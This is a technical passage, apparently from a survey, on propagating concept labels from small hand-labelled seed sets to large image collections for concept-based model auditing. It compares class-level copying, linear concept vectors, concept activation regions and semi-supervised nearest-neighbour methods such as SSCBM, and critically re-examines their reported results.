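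Many concepts are this rare. LVIS is a collection of photographs with labels for 1,203 kinds of object. *MosaicFusion* (2023) reports that 337 of these kinds are labelled in at most 10 of about 100,000 training images, and another 461 in 11 to 100. If the labels reflect how often the objects occur, a random sample of 300 images would miss any given one of these 798 kinds at least 74% of the time. Even a few thousand images provide little evidence about a typical kind of object. *LVIS* (2019) reports 977 kinds in the dataset's first 5,000 images, with a median of nine instances each.

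A concept in only 0.01% of the images can still affect a classifier. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a pattern to a few training images of one class. They then measured how often adding it to a test image raised the predicted probability of that class by more than a set amount. Networks could learn the connection between the pattern and the class from one to three altered images in training sets of 50,000 or 60,000. That pattern was strong random noise covering the whole image, and smaller patterns generally had less effect.

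Yang and colleagues also tried natural backgrounds, such as autumn scenery or water. They removed all training images with a given background and put back a few from a single class. Putting back ten images, about 0.02% of the training set, significantly increased mistaken predictions of that class in five of nine trials. A random sample of 300 training images would contain none of the ten about 94% of the time.

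Concept-based methods often leave out rare concepts from the start. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) notes that one method uses only concepts with at least ten examples, and that Koh and colleagues' bottleneck models use only bird attributes that are common in at least ten species. In the paper's human studies, people could handle at most 32 concepts. A summary for human readers can therefore reasonably leave out rare concepts, but anyone auditing a model for hidden shortcuts has to look for them.

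### More than three classes

SECA's sample-size experiment covered only tasks with two or three classes. Soilis expected a third class to require more images but found no clear difference. Balayn and colleagues think tasks with many more classes would probably need more images.

If the three-class task needed 300 images because each class needs 100, a classifier with 1,000 classes would need 100,000. At SECA's rate, that would take 14,000 hours of work and cost $210,000 at $15 an hour. This estimate assumes that the number of images needed grows linearly with the number of classes, and the step from two classes to three is far too small to test that assumption.

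*Now You See Me (CME)* (2020), which presents a method for extracting concepts from a trained network, used 100 labelled images for dSprites, a set of simple drawn shapes. For CUB, which covers 200 bird species, it used 15 per species, or 3,000 in total. At 15 per class, 1,000 classes would take 15,000 images and 2,100 hours of labelling. But the two datasets differ in much more than the number of classes, and the researchers had not yet systematically studied how the results depend on the number of labels.

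How quickly the number of labelled images must grow with the number of classes probably depends on the question. Wheels look much the same on ambulances, vans and buses, so a method that learns to recognise wheels can share examples between classes. But an auditor who wants to know how often wheels appear in each class needs a separate sample for each. With 100 images per class the margin of error is up to 10 percentage points, and with 15 it is up to 25. It may be enough to study only the classes that matter. At 100 images each, ten easily confused classes would need 1,000 images, which would take 140 hours to label.

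### Uses that need a score for every image

A sample of images is enough to compute a dataset-level score for a common concept. But researchers need labels or scores for individual images throughout the collection to explain single predictions, train a concept bottleneck model, find every image with a suspect concept, or study rare combinations of concepts.

Explaining why a classifier classified a photograph as an ambulance requires knowing which concepts are in that photograph. People can label those concepts on request, which is practical when someone occasionally complains about a prediction but not when a system must explain every prediction.

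A developer can train a concept bottleneck model with some of the training labels left blank. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a model rather than a person labels up to 1,000 images per concept, because labelling the full dataset would have taken too much computation. Images without any concept labels are not used to train the concept layer. The trained layer can then predict concepts for all images, and those predictions are propagated labels.

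Some methods for training a classifier to ignore a misleading cue also need to know which training images contain it. *SpurCon* (2026) labelled ten images by hand for each combination of class and cue and estimated the labels of the rest. The classifier still beat the baseline when 20% of the hand-made labels were wrong, so training of this kind may tolerate more labelling errors than explaining a single image would.

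A sample can show how common a suspect concept is, but removing the concept from the training data requires finding the images that contain it. Some photographs of harmless skin lesions contain coloured calibration patches, and a classifier can learn to treat a patch as a sign that a lesion is benign. *S²COPE* (2026) describes a search for these patches in 29,967 images. Of the images flagged, 95.5% had a patch, and the search found 83.4% of all the images with patches. The researchers then inserted a patch into images of malignant lesions that the classifier had correctly identified. The classifier got 74.9% of the altered images wrong, compared with 59.9% after retraining on the filtered data. The patches that the search missed may partly explain why so much of the effect remained.

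*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) uses a concept vector to score every unlabelled image for the suspect concept. The scores help annotators find further examples, and a person can check the results. Correcting labelling errors then improves the vector for the next round.

### Rare combinations

Auditors need images with unusual combinations of concepts to tell two explanations apart. If nearly every ambulance has both a red cross and a flashing light, only the few images with just one of them can show which matters to the classifier.

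If two concepts are independent, the share of images with both is the product of their base rates. Two concepts that each occur in 5% of images occur together in only 0.25%, so you need about 1,200 images for a 95% chance of seeing the pair at least once. A sample of 300 would miss it 47% of the time. If the concepts tend not to occur together, a sample is even more likely to miss the pair, as the counts in *Mind the GAP* (2024) show for two standard datasets, CelebA and Waterbirds. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and Waterbirds contains pictures of birds against land or water backgrounds.

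| | Blond men in CelebA | Waterbirds on land in Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 162,770 | 4,795 |
| Share with each concept | 15% blond, 42% men | 23% waterbirds, 74% on land |
| Expected number with both, if independent | about 10,200 | about 825 |
| Actual number with both | 1,387 | 56 |
| Average number in a random sample of 300 | 2.6 | 3.5 |

Blond hair and men are both common in CelebA, so 300 images would be enough to estimate the share of either, but the sample would contain only two or three blond men. If a classifier got two of three right, its true accuracy on blond men could be anywhere from about 9% to 99%.

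To find 100 photographs of blond men by random sampling, a team would have to look at about 11,700 photographs, which would take 1,600 hours at SECA's rate. If the dataset already had hair colour labels, the team could look only at photographs of blond people and would need about 1,750 of them, or 245 hours.

Propagated labels can reduce the work of searching, but small error rates matter more for rare combinations. Suppose a method labels hair colour and sex in CelebA, each with 98% accuracy, and its errors are random and independent. It would correctly label about 1,330 images of blond men. It would also label about 1,790 other images "blond man", mostly images of men with other hair colours, which are 48 times as common as images of blond men. Only 43% of the images labelled "blond man" would show one.

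## Copying labels by class and training a classifier on the seed images

The simplest way to label a large collection is to decide once whether a concept belongs to a class and copy the answer to every image of that class. The next simplest is to train a small classifier on the embeddings of the seed images and use it to label the rest. Both need very little computation, so a more elaborate method is worth using only if it produces better labels.

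### One set of labels for each class

Koh and colleagues copied labels by class when they took a majority vote on CUB. If workers had marked black wings in more than half of the crow photographs, every crow got the label "black wings". Some of the noise in the original labels came from attributes that are hard to tell apart. Some workers might call a species' belly red and others rufous, a reddish brown.

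Voting removes this kind of noise well. CUB has about 30 training photographs per species. If each worker is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, a vote over 30 photographs goes wrong about one time in 4,000. With five photographs, it goes wrong about 6% of the time.

Animals with Attributes 2, another common test set, needs no vote because its labels already describe whole classes. According to *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), it has 37,322 images of 50 kinds of animal and 85 attributes for each kind. Labelling the classes takes 50 × 85 = 4,250 judgements, whereas labelling every image separately would take about 3.2 million.

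### What copying gets wrong

If a share $p$ of a class's images contain a concept, the majority label copied to every image in the class is correct for a share $\max(p, 1-p)$ of them, and no other single label does better. For example, if 60% of the photographs of a species show a red patch and the rest show females without one, 40% of the copied labels are wrong, however many seed images people label.

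Koh and colleagues acknowledge that hidden body parts, sex and age cause exceptions. Season does too, since a male American goldfinch is bright yellow in summer and brownish in winter. A few birds, such as albinos, also look unusual. Saralajew and colleagues explain that each CUB worker also gave a certainty score from 1 to 4, where 1 meant that the attribute was not visible. Koh and colleagues used this visibility information when they tested corrections to the model's concepts, but not in training, so their models learned to predict the leg colour of birds whose legs were hidden.

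Copying also distorts dataset-level scores. Take 150 ambulances and 150 vans, and measure the association between concept and class with Cramér's V.

| Concept | Ambulances with it | Vans with it | True V | V after copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 90 | 10 | 0.57 | 1 |
| Flashing light | 60 | 15 | 0.35 | 0 |

The cross becomes a perfect marker of ambulances, and the flashing light disappears because most ambulances don't show one.

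Copied labels also cannot explain a classifier's errors within a class, which is a bigger problem for an auditor. If the classifier mistakes ambulances for vans whenever the cross is out of view, an auditor would discover this by comparing the concepts in correctly classified ambulances with those in misclassified ones. But copying gives every ambulance the same labels, so the comparison shows no difference. When the true classes are unknown, the auditor has to copy labels from the predicted class, which is worse. A misclassified ambulance then gets the labels of a van, and these seem to justify the mistake.

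Koh and colleagues' other dataset, of 36,369 knee X-rays, shows a problem with using a group's labels in place of individual ones. Radiologists graded each knee for arthritis, but they judged most of the other concepts, such as bone spurs, only in patients who had reached a certain grade in at least one knee. The researchers assumed these concepts were absent in everyone else. As a result, they could not use the concepts to distinguish most knees of the lowest grade from those of the next grade up, and had to merge the two grades.

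### A benchmark that copying can win

When a benchmark treats class-level labels as the truth, copying labels from the true class scores 100% by definition, and copying them from a predicted class also does well. Koh and colleagues' ordinary bird classifier named the wrong species 17.5% of the time. If about 20% of concept labels are positive, two species picked at random differ on at most 32% of concepts on average. Looking up the labels of the predicted species would therefore give an error of at most 0.175 × 0.32, or about 6%, if the wrong guesses were random. Real mistakes are mostly between similar species, so the error should be lower. Koh and colleagues' linear probes on the same classifier got 9% of concepts wrong, so a lookup table that uses only the predicted species would beat them on this benchmark.

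Class-level labels also let a model predict concepts from anything that identifies the species, including the background. Koh and colleagues tested this by pasting the birds onto new backgrounds. They gave each species one type of background in training, such as a forest path, and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The bottleneck models got about 7% of concepts wrong, compared with 3% on the original photographs. The models had probably learned to use the background to predict some concepts.

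A fair test of any method on CUB therefore needs the original labels of individual photographs, noisy as they are.

### Training a classifier on the seeds

A seed classifier can give different labels to two images of the same class. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the seed images through a trained network and record the embedding $z$ of each.
2. Find a direction $w$ that separates the embeddings of images with the concept from those without it.
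3. Give every other image the score $s(x) = w \cdot z(x) + b$.
4. Choose the threshold above which a score counts as "present", using seed images kept out of step 2.

There are two common ways to find $w$. Logistic regression treats $1/(1+e^{-s(x)})$ as the probability that the concept is present and adjusts $w$ and $b$ to fit the seed labels, with a penalty on large weights. The difference of means is simpler:

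$$w = \bar z_{\text{present}} - \bar z_{\text{absent}}.$$

This $w$ is a concept vector like the one in TCAV. The score $s(x)$ estimates whether a photograph shows the concept, whereas TCAV's sensitivity $S(x)$ measures the concept's effect on the prediction. A photograph of a police car may well have a high $s(x)$ for "flashing light" even if flashing lights don't affect the classifier's prediction.

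Wenkmann and Garreau recommend the difference of means to anyone who needs a stable vector. Its vector varied least for a given amount of computing, and earlier work found the method about 46 times as fast as logistic regression. But they did not test which method gives the most accurate labels, and the most stable vector may not be the best at separating images. With a few hundred seeds, both methods are fast enough that it makes sense to compare them on held-out images.

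### How many examples, and which ones

Kim and colleagues needed only 30 pictures for the concept "arms". Wenkmann and Garreau note that concepts in Broden, a widely used collection of labelled images, have 50 examples on average. A random seed set of 300 images contains 50 examples of a concept only if the concept occurs in about 17% of images. To find 50 examples of a concept that occurs in 1% of images, people would have to look at about 5,000 images.

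Even thousands of labelled images may be too few for the rarest concepts. Koh and colleagues had 21,340 X-rays for training and still dropped 8 of 18 concepts because each was absent from at least 95% of the X-rays. These concepts had too few positive examples to be predicted accurately, and including them made the predicted arthritis grades less accurate.

Images without the concept are cheaper, since random unlabelled images can stand in for them. If the concept has base rate $p$, a share $p$ of the random images will contain it by accident. Their mean embedding is then $p\,\bar z_{\text{present}} + (1-p)\,\bar z_{\text{absent}}$, and subtracting it from the mean of the concept images gives

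$$(1-p)\,(\bar z_{\text{present}} - \bar z_{\text{absent}}).$$

The vector is shorter but points the same way, so on average the accidental positives do not change how it ranks images. This assumes that the concept images are typical of those in the collection. If people picked only the clearest examples, the direction can also change.

Adding random images has diminishing returns. Wenkmann and Garreau's result that the variance falls as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random images, holds for a fixed set of concept images. If the concept images are also a random sample, of size $n$, the variance of the difference of means is roughly proportional to $1/n + 1/N$. With 50 concept images, going from 50 random images to an unlimited number only halves the variance. Reducing it further requires more labelled examples of the concept.

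Adding random images also lowers the predicted probabilities. In Wenkmann and Garreau's analysis of logistic regression, the odds of "present" shrink in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random images, so ten times as many cut the odds to about a tenth. The ranking may hardly change, but with enough random images, a threshold of 50% would mark almost every image "absent". The threshold has to be set using seed images that people have labelled "present" or "absent", with both kinds in their natural proportions.

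Researchers disagree about whether to split the random images into several batches and fit a vector to each. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend this for TCAV scores, whereas Schnoor and colleagues argue for fitting one vector to all the images and using it with their smoother score. For labelling images, both papers support using a single vector fitted to all the images, because it is the most stable.

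### Which network and which layer

Every layer of a network gives a different embedding. Wenkmann and Garreau cite earlier findings that a concept's direction changes from layer to layer, overlaps with the directions of related concepts, and can depend on where in the image the concept appears. The practical solution is to fit a classifier at several layers and keep the one that best predicts held-out seed labels. Koh and colleagues did this for the X-rays, and the output of the network's last convolutional block worked best. The correlation between predicted and true concepts was only 0.72, compared with 0.84 for a bottleneck model trained on the concepts.

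The embedding doesn't have to come from the classifier under audit. In *Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2021) compared embeddings from the network they were auditing, which marks obstacles on the road as "lost cargo", with embeddings from VGG-16, a general image classifier. They measured precision among the 50 highest-scoring image patches.

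| Concept | Embeddings from the audited network | Embeddings from VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | about 0.5 | about 0.9 |
| Bobby cars (ride-on toy cars) | about 0.4 | about 0.7 |

The audited network was trained only to tell cargo, road and background apart, which did little to make it represent dogs and toy cars differently. The general network is clearly better for labelling images. But the audited network's poor result is also useful, because a network that barely distinguishes dogs from other obstacles is unlikely to treat them differently. An auditor can therefore use a general network to produce the labels and the audited one to test whether a concept matters.

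### Concepts that no single direction separates

A linear classifier fails if the images with a concept lie in several separate groups with other images in between. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, give the example of a network that classifies tigers, lions, cows and zebras. Training requires the network to separate the four animals, but not to group the striped ones together. If the four groups lie at the corners of a square, with tigers and zebras at opposite corners, no straight line separates striped from unstriped.

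Their alternative measures how close an embedding $h$ is to the examples on each side. With $N$ examples $h_i^+$ that have the concept and $N$ examples $h_i^-$ that lack it, the concept density is

$$\rho(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \kappa(h, h_i^+) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \kappa(h, h_i^-),$$

where the kernel $\kappa$ is a function that is larger the closer two embeddings are. A positive density suggests that the concept is present. In practice, Crabbé and van der Schaar fit a support vector classifier, which draws a curved boundary and needs only some of the examples to do so. The part of the space on the concept's side is the concept activation region. They report that these regions describe where concepts lie more accurately than single vectors do, and that the resulting class-level scores agree better with human annotations.

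The square is a worst case, because embeddings usually have hundreds of dimensions. A flat boundary can divide four compact groups in any way if they do not lie in one plane. The problem is more likely when a concept spans many classes or varies a lot within each. A region also needs seed examples in every group. If all the striped seeds are zebras, the density near the tigers will be close to zero and the method will have almost no evidence about them.

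Crabbé and van der Schaar's dataset-level score, TCAR, is the share of a class's images that fall inside the concept's region and so receive the propagated label. A TCAR score of 0.9 for "red cross" in the ambulance class means that the seed classifier labels 90% of ambulance images as containing a cross, but it is not evidence that the network uses the cross to recognise ambulances.

### Letting the classifier propose examples

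Zhao and colleagues built a system called ConceptExtract to make seed labelling faster. It cuts the images into patches, embeds them and displays similar patches next to each other. A user who notices a recurring pattern, such as orange and black stripes, marks four or five patches that show it and as many that don't. A small network trains on these for about 50 seconds, then gives every patch a score between 0 and 1. The user looks through the scores, labels more patches, especially those with confident but wrong scores, and retrains the network.

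The researchers tested this on 2,533 patches of road scenes that already had detailed labels. Users labelled ten positive and ten negative patches in the first round and four of each in each of the next three, 44 in total. For "standard objects", these labels covered about 3% of the data, and about 80% of the 100 highest-scoring patches were correct. "Bobby cars" were harder, and fewer than half of the top patches beyond the first 50 were correct even when the network trained on all the labels.

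The system also did better than a standard procedure in which people label the patches whose predicted labels are least certain, even when the system's users labelled only two positive and two negative patches per round. But the users also cropped patches to show just the concept, so the gain may come partly from cropping.

These results show that the system is good at finding examples. They are weaker evidence that it can label a whole collection, because precision among the top 100 patches doesn't measure how many patches with the concept have low scores. An auditor could use such a system to collect positive seeds for a rare concept quickly, but would still need a separate random sample to set the threshold and measure errors, because the patches a user picks are not typical of the collection.

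### The same concept from a different dataset

Borrowing another project's labelled images takes even less work, but it can change the explanation. In *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues used concept labels from two datasets, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images), to explain one network that sorts photographs into 365 types of scene.

They first fitted a simple model that predicts the network's output from the concepts in each image. The top concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, and plaything and road with Pascal. The top concepts for "corn field" included field and plant with ADE20k, but tyre and dog with Pascal. They then used NetDissect to name 123 of the network's internal units, and 60 got very different names with the two datasets. One unit was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse"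 with Pascal.

For TCAV, they compared the concept vectors for 32 concepts that each appeared in more than 1% of the images. The vectors worked well on their own datasets, with average AUCs of 0.92 and 0.88. But the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same concept was only about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. For comparison, two random directions in a 512-dimensional space have a cosine similarity within 0.09 of zero 95% of the time.

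Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the datasets are the cause. For example, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. But two vectors with a low cosine could still label images the same way, since many directions can separate the same examples in a space with hundreds of dimensions. For propagation, a more direct test is to score Pascal's images with the ADE20k vector and measure how far the AUC falls.

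The researchers recommend labelled images that resemble the network's training data. Seeds drawn at random from the collection meet this condition automatically. Artificial seeds are riskier. *CoProNN* (Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann, 2024) uses an image generator to produce examples from phrases such as "white animal with black stripes". This makes examples of any concept very easy to produce, but some of the pictures look distorted and unrealistic, so a classifier trained on them needs to be checked on real photographs.

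### Concepts that are harder to learn than classes

When people explain "bathroom" by "toilet", they usually assume that the network recognises the toilet first. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether this is plausible by training linear classifiers for the concepts and comparing their performance with the network's performance on the classes. They used average precision, which summarises precision over all thresholds, and adjusted it so that concepts and classes had the same base rate.

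| Dataset | Median for concepts | Median for classes |
|---|---|---|
| Broden concepts and scene classes | 7.6% | 37.5% |
| CUB attributes and bird species | 2.3% | 65.9% |

The concept figures look worse than they are because the shared base rate is low. For scenes it is 1 in 365, and at that rate a classifier that finds 90% of positives and wrongly marks 10% of negatives has a precision of 2.4%. The comparison also favours the classes, because the network trained on them directly. Still, the gap is large. For each of ten scenes, at least one of the five most important concepts was harder to learn than the scene itself. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while its concepts ranged from 39.9% for "toilet" down to 9.6% for "screen door". Since the network recognises bathrooms more reliably than toilets, it probably uses something besides toilets to identify bathrooms.

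This matters for propagation because a seed classifier may use the same shortcut. If most of the toilets in the seed images are in bathrooms, the classifier can score well by recognising bathrooms, and it will then mark a toilet in bathrooms where none is visible. This amounts to copying labels by class, with the added work of training a classifier. Measuring the AUC separately within each class reveals the shortcut, because labels copied by class score exactly 0.5 there.

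### How many concepts people can label

Ramaswamy and colleagues also asked 125 crowd workers to look at photographs and guess which of four classes the network had predicted. Some workers first marked which concepts from a list were present. Others saw ten example images for each class instead of concepts.

| Explanation | Median time per image | Present concepts that workers found | Correct guesses |
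|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

When asked about the ideal list length, 82% of the workers chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% chose 64. The proposed limit of 32 is based on these preferences and on the decline in the share of concepts found. No worker did the task with more than 32 concepts, and the guesses were about as accurate with 32 as with 8.

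The decline matters to anyone collecting seed labels from a list, since workers given 32 concepts missed more than four in ten of those present. Splitting the list into four lists of eight would raise the time per image from about 46 seconds to 70, so 300 images would take 5.8 hours instead of 3.9. If the length of the list caused the decline, workers would then find about 72% of the concepts instead of 57%. Random misses would do little harm to a concept vector, but people are more likely to miss small or faint examples, and a classifier trained on their labels will tend to miss those too.

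## Nearest-neighbour labels and semi-supervised training

A nearest-neighbour method labels each new photograph by looking up the seed images most similar to it, whereas a seed classifier reduces all the seed images to one direction per concept. The method needs no training of its own and, like a concept activation region, can handle a concept whose images fall into several separate groups.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) build on this idea in *Semi-supervised Concept Bottleneck Models*. Semi-supervised training uses labelled and unlabelled images together. Their model, SSCBM, first gives each unlabelled image a label propagated from its neighbours, then trains a concept bottleneck model on the result.

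### Averaging the labels of similar images

The cosine distance between two embeddings is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0 when they point the same way. For an unlabelled image, the method finds the $k$ closest seed images, at distances $d_1, \dots, d_k$, and averages their labels $c_j$ with weights that fall as distance grows:

$$\hat c = \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j c_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{1/d_j}{\sum_{m=1}^{k} 1/d_m}.$$

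Suppose the three nearest seeds to a photograph have these labels for "flashing light":

| Distance | 1/distance | Weight | Label | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.57 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 5 | 0.14 | 1 | 0.14 |

The propagated label is 0.71. This is not a calibrated probability, because the weights depend only on the ratios of the distances. Seeds at 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2 would also give 0.71, although none of them resembles the photograph much. Users should therefore also record the distance to the nearest seed, and treat labels from distant seeds as missing.

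The 2024 preprint sets $k$ to 2. If the two seeds agree, the label is exactly 0 or 1, and if they disagree, the closer seed's label takes precedence. With so few neighbours, mistakes in the seed labels matter a great deal. If 300 seeds are used to label a million images, each seed is the nearest for about 3,300 images on average.

### When similar images differ in the concept

The method assumes that images with similar embeddings have the same concepts, but embeddings mostly reflect a photograph's overall properties, such as the species, the scene or the camera angle. So the nearest neighbour of an ambulance whose cross is out of view may well be another ambulance with its cross visible.

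In the earlier example, 60% of ambulances show a cross. If an ambulance's nearest neighbours are always ambulances but otherwise random, a label copied from the nearest one is correct with probability $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$. A majority vote of three neighbours raises this to 53%. Labelling every ambulance "cross" would be right 60% of the time, so nearest neighbours can do worse than copying labels by class.

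The dataset-level score would still be correct, because about 60% of the ambulances would get the label. But the seed images already gave that figure, so the propagated labels would add nothing to it.

Copying concept labels from an image's nearest seeds works better than copying them from random seeds. Two ambulances photographed from the same side, for example, are likely to show the same markings. A concept that changes the whole picture, such as snow or darkness, probably affects the embedding strongly, but a small flashing light may hardly affect it. An auditor can check which concepts this method labels accurately by labelling each seed from the other seeds and measuring the AUC within each class.

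### A second label from the regions of the image

A neighbour's label is a guess about a photograph based on other photographs. SSCBM therefore computes a second label from the photograph itself. It starts from a concept embedding model and its list of numbers $\hat c_i$ for each concept. The network also produces a feature map, a grid with a list of numbers $V_{p,q}$ for each position $(p,q)$. SSCBM compares each concept with each position and averages the results over the $P \times Q$ grid:

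$$H_{p,q,i} = \frac{\hat c_i \cdot V_{p,q}}{\lVert \hat c_i \rVert \, \lVert V_{p,q} \rVert}, \qquad s_i = \frac{1}{PQ}\sum_{p,q} H_{p,q,i}.$$

The values $H$ form a heatmap for the concept. If the average $s_i$ is above a threshold (0.6 in the preprint), the region label is "present".

Averaging makes this method poor at detecting small things. Suppose a flashing light fills one cell of a 7 × 7 grid. If that cell has a similarity of 0.9 and the other 48 have 0.1, the average is only 0.12. Most of the grid has to match the concept to pass the threshold. That can happen because each cell of a deep layer usually depends on most or all of the photograph, but then the region label is hardly local.

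Binary cross-entropy (BCE) penalises a prediction $p$ for a label $c$ by $-c\log p-(1-c)\log(1-p)$, which is large when the prediction is confident and wrong. The alignment loss uses it to pull the region labels towards the neighbour labels on the unlabelled images:

$$L_{\text{align}} = \mathrm{BCE}(\hat c_{\text{img}}, \hat c_{\text{align}}),$$

where $\hat c_{\text{img}}$ comes from the neighbours and $\hat c_{\text{align}}$ from the regions. A yes-or-no region label would provide no gradient to learn from, so in practice the training presumably uses the scores $s_i$ before thresholding. The full objective is

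$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda_1 L_c + \lambda_2 L_{\text{align}}.$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ and $L_c$ are the class and concept losses of an ordinary bottleneck model, except that $L_c$ covers only human-labelled images. The preprint gives $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.1$. Human judgements enter the alignment loss only through the seeds, so if both kinds of label follow the species instead of the concept, they can agree and both be wrong. Another paper called *Semi-supervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Bae, Shin and Lee, also addresses this danger and adds a way to limit the effect of wrong propagated labels during training.

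SSCBM is a new classifier. Someone auditing an existing ambulance classifier could use SSCBM's concept predictions to label the photographs, but how SSCBM predicts "ambulance" does not explain how the existing classifier does.

### Results on four datasets

Hu and colleagues tested SSCBM on images of birds (CUB), animals (Animals with Attributes 2), white blood cells (WBCatt) and skin lesions (7-point). The table shows the share of concept labels each model got right. The last column gives the result for the better of two bottleneck models trained with concept labels for every image.

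| Dataset | SSCBM, one labelled image per class | SSCBM, 10% of images labelled | Best fully supervised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 88.99% (200 images) | 90.88% | 96.39% |
| Animals | 85.05% (50 images) | 96.48% | 96.48% |
| Blood cells | 91.48% (5 images) | 93.98% | 95.33% |
| Skin lesions | 66.58% (5 images) | 73.67% | 77.15% |

On the bird images, SSCBM made about two and a half times as many concept errors as the best fully supervised model. It identified the right species 67.67% of the time, compared with 79.82% for the supervised model. Hu and colleagues nonetheless describe SSCBM as only slightly worse.

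They also write that SSCBM beats every baseline, which is true for concept accuracy but not for class accuracy. A method that takes its concepts from a language model, with no human concept labels, identified the bird species correctly in 74.31% of images. SSCBM reached 70.07% with a fifth of the images labelled.

Labelling 10% of a million images means labelling 100,000, so the column with one labelled image per class is closer to what a small team could manage.

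### How much the class labels explain

SSCBM was trained with the class label of every image, and only concept labels were missing. On two of the four datasets, the missing labels can be filled in from the class alone, because all images in a class share the same concept labels. The animal dataset assigns concept labels to whole classes. For the bird dataset, SSCBM uses the same setting as earlier concept embedding models, and *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) confirms that this setting gives each image the majority-vote labels of its class.

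One labelled image per class would therefore be enough to label the whole training set without error. On test images, a lookup table can use the predicted class, as with Koh and colleagues' bird classifier. With one labelled image per species, SSCBM predicted the wrong species 33.3% of the time, so by the same calculation the table's error is at most 0.333 × 0.32, or about 10.6%, and its accuracy is at least 89.4%. SSCBM's own concept predictions were 88.99% accurate.

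The gap is wider for the animals. SSCBM named the wrong animal 11% of the time, and two kinds of animal chosen at random differ on at most about half of their attributes. A lookup table should therefore be correct about 94.5% of the time, compared with 85.05% for SSCBM. Both estimates treat the classifier's mistakes as random, so they are probably too low.

These two datasets therefore mostly measure whether a network recognises the class. Labels for individual photographs are much harder to predict. Saralajew and colleagues trained a fully supervised concept embedding model on each version of the bird labels. It reached an accuracy of 94.9% and an AUC of 0.90 with the majority-vote labels, but only 79.8% and 0.67 with the original judgements of each photograph. Noise in the original judgements explains part of the drop, but no propagation method is likely to do much better than a model trained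 on all the labels.

Blood cells and skin lesions are better tests because their labels describe individual images. But SSCBM got 91.48% of the blood-cell attributes right with labels for five cells, one of each type. The cell type evidently determines most of the attributes, and the paper doesn't compare SSCBM with a lookup table from cell type to attributes. The skin lesions are therefore the most demanding test. Hu and colleagues report accuracy but not AUC or F1, so it is unclear how close a constant answer would come to SSCBM's 73.67% accuracy.

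### Which of the two labels helps

Hu and colleagues retrained SSCBM without the neighbour labels and then without the region labels. With 10% of images labelled, concept accuracy was as follows.

| Dataset | Full model | Without neighbour labels | Without region labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 90.88% | 91.02% | 80.60% |
| Blood cells | 93.98% | 92.91% | 60.49% |
| Skin lesions | 73.67% | 70.06% | 56.07% |

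They conclude that removing the neighbour labels significantly degrades the model. But on the birds, removing them changed almost nothing, and at this ratio the model without them was marginally better. The table gives one figure per setting with no measure of variation, so differences of a fraction of a point mean little.

Nearest-neighbour labels helped modestly when human labels were scarcest. With one labelled image per class, removing them lowered concept accuracy by 1.2 percentage points on the birds, 3.0 on the blood cells and 4.3 on the skin lesions. It also lowered bird species accuracy from 66.72% to 59.89%. On the skin lesions, the labels helped at every ratio, by 0.6 to 4.3 points.

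The last column is harder to explain. Without region labels, concept accuracy on the birds stayed between 80.6% and 80.9% whether people had labelled one image per species or five. A model that always answered "absent" would score about the same, so this one seems to have learned almost nothing about the concepts, even though it still had the human labels and the neighbour labels to train on.

The same paper includes a simpler baseline, an ordinary concept embedding model trained on human and neighbour labels. It scored 84.03% on the birds, 72.25% on the blood cells and 72.23% on the skin lesions. The collapse may therefore be due more to how that version was trained than to the value of region labels.

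Class accuracy barely fell. On the blood cells, the version without region labels predicted only 60.49% of concepts correctly but 99.64% of cell types. A concept embedding model can do this because its embeddings carry information about the class that its concept scores lack. When Saralajew and colleagues trained a linear classifier on only the concept scores of such a model, it identified bird species with 69.7% accuracy, compared with 76.9% for the model itself. High class accuracy is therefore not evidence that the propagated concept labels are correct.

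Hu and colleagues support the region labels with example heatmaps that highlight the right part of the bird. Saralajew and colleagues tested a related question systematically, using a model that scores each concept from a single small patch. After training on majority-vote labels, the highest-scoring patch was near the right body part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The head identifies the species, so the model had learned to use it to score concepts for the rest of the bird. Training on the labels of individual photographs changed the figures to 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts. Comparing an image's regions with a concept does not ensure that the right region decides the label, especially if the seed labels are assigned by class.

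### Medical images and hypergraphs

SSCBM finds neighbours with a network trained on everyday photographs, which may measure similarity between ultrasound scans poorly. Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) address this in *Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model*. Their model, HyperCBM, finds neighbours with a copy of the encoder it is training on the medical images, and updates that copy after each pass through the data.

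It also adds two hypergraphs, which are graphs whose edges can each link any number of points. The first links concepts with similar embeddings within an image, so that evidence for one concept can affect the score of another. The second links similar positions in the image's feature map and smooths their features. Labels still pass between images only through the nearest labelled neighbours, with the same reciprocal weighting as in SSCBM but using Euclidean distances.

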